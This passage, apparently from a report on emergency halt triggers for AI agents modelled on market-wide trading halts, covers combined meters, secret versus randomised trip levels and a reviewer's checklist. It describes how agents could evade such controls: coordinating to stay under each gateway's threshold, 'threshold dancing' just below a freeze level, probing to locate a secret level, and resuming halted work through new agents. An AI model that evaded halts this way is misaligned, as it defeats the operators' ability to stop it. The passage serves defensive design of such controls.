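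For agents, the remedy is a shared identifier for each owner and a combined count across gateways. Suppose ten gateways each carry 1,000 messages a minute and trip at 3,000. A group of agents that adds 1,500 messages a minute at each gateway raises traffic to 2.5 times normal without tripping any of them. A combined meter would catch this because it can have a lower threshold. If the gateways' normal fluctuations are independent, they partly cancel out, so the combined meter can trip at about 1.6 times normal with no more false alarms than a single gateway has at three times normal.

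### Published or secret trip levels

Market-wide halts and price bands have published trip levels. The SEC argued in 2022 that market participants' experience with four market-wide halts should help trading stay orderly in a future one. Outsiders can also check a published rule and prepare for it, and a company that loses money in a halt can see that the operator followed the rule.

The argument for keeping a trigger level secret is that participants who know it can stay just below it. Aiersilan and Savitt simulated a market in which three of the eight agents were "threshold dancers", which exploit the rules by operating close to the level that would freeze them. Of the seven markets they tested, this one had the highest total gains, but it had an elevated harmful share of 35 percent and failed their success criteria in every run. They conclude that operators should respond in proportion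 to risk instead of relying on a single cut-off. Fees that rise with activity would do this and leave agents no sharp cut-off to stay below.

A fixed secret level probably won't stay secret. If it lies somewhere between 2 and 10 times normal traffic, a participant that can raise traffic at will could narrow it down to a range of 0.25 times normal traffic in five attempts. Employees and business partners may also learn it, which would give them an unfair advantage. Secrecy also doesn't remove the magnet effect, since agents that know a halt is possible may rush to act earlier if they can't tell how close it is.

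A reasonable compromise is to publish what the trigger measures, how it responds and how activity restarts, along with a range for the trip level. The operator then draws the level at random each day, say between 2.5 and 3.5 times normal, and records it for reviewers. Probing the trigger on one day reveals nothing about the next day's level. This adds little delay. If activity doubles every 20 seconds, it takes about ten seconds to rise from the bottom of that range to the top.

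### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should ask for evidence on each of the following points before an operator switches the trigger on.

| Point | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Delay in each replayed incident, including the slowest, next to the shortest plausible escape time | Only an average, or only the incidents that the designer used to set the trip level |
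| False-alarm record | Number of checks and false trips on normal records, and the cost of each trip | A claim of 1 in a million that rests on a few quiet months |
| Coverage | A list of control points, the share of agents each can stop, and known routes around them | One company's traffic standing in for everyone's |
| Stop confirmation | Results of a drill under heavy load, with agents in mid-task, that records the last action after the stop and whether new agents resume the work | An agent's own report that it has stopped |
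| Restart | A rehearsal from halt to normal service, with the backlog, any duplicate orders and the name of whoever approves each stage | A written plan that nobody has tried |
| Misuse | A simulation in which agents know about the trigger, and an estimate of what it costs to trip it on purpose | Tests in which every agent is unaware of the trigger |

The reviewer should also ask what happens if the meter fails. In 2022 the market-wide halt depended on an index that S&P calculated at three sites, but no independent organisation maintained a backup. S&P said it planned to set one up.

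Someone other than the operator should run at least some of the tests. The exchanges run the market-wide halts, and they judged those of March 2020 more favourably than the SEC did using the same study.

The operator should repeat the review whenever it adds a new model or a large group of agents, and after near misses. Exchanges must review the market-wide halt after a 5 percent fall, which is about 70 percent of the way to the first trip level. An operator could likewise investigate whenever its signal gets 70 percent of the way from normal to the trip level, and so gather evidence about the trigger without a halt.
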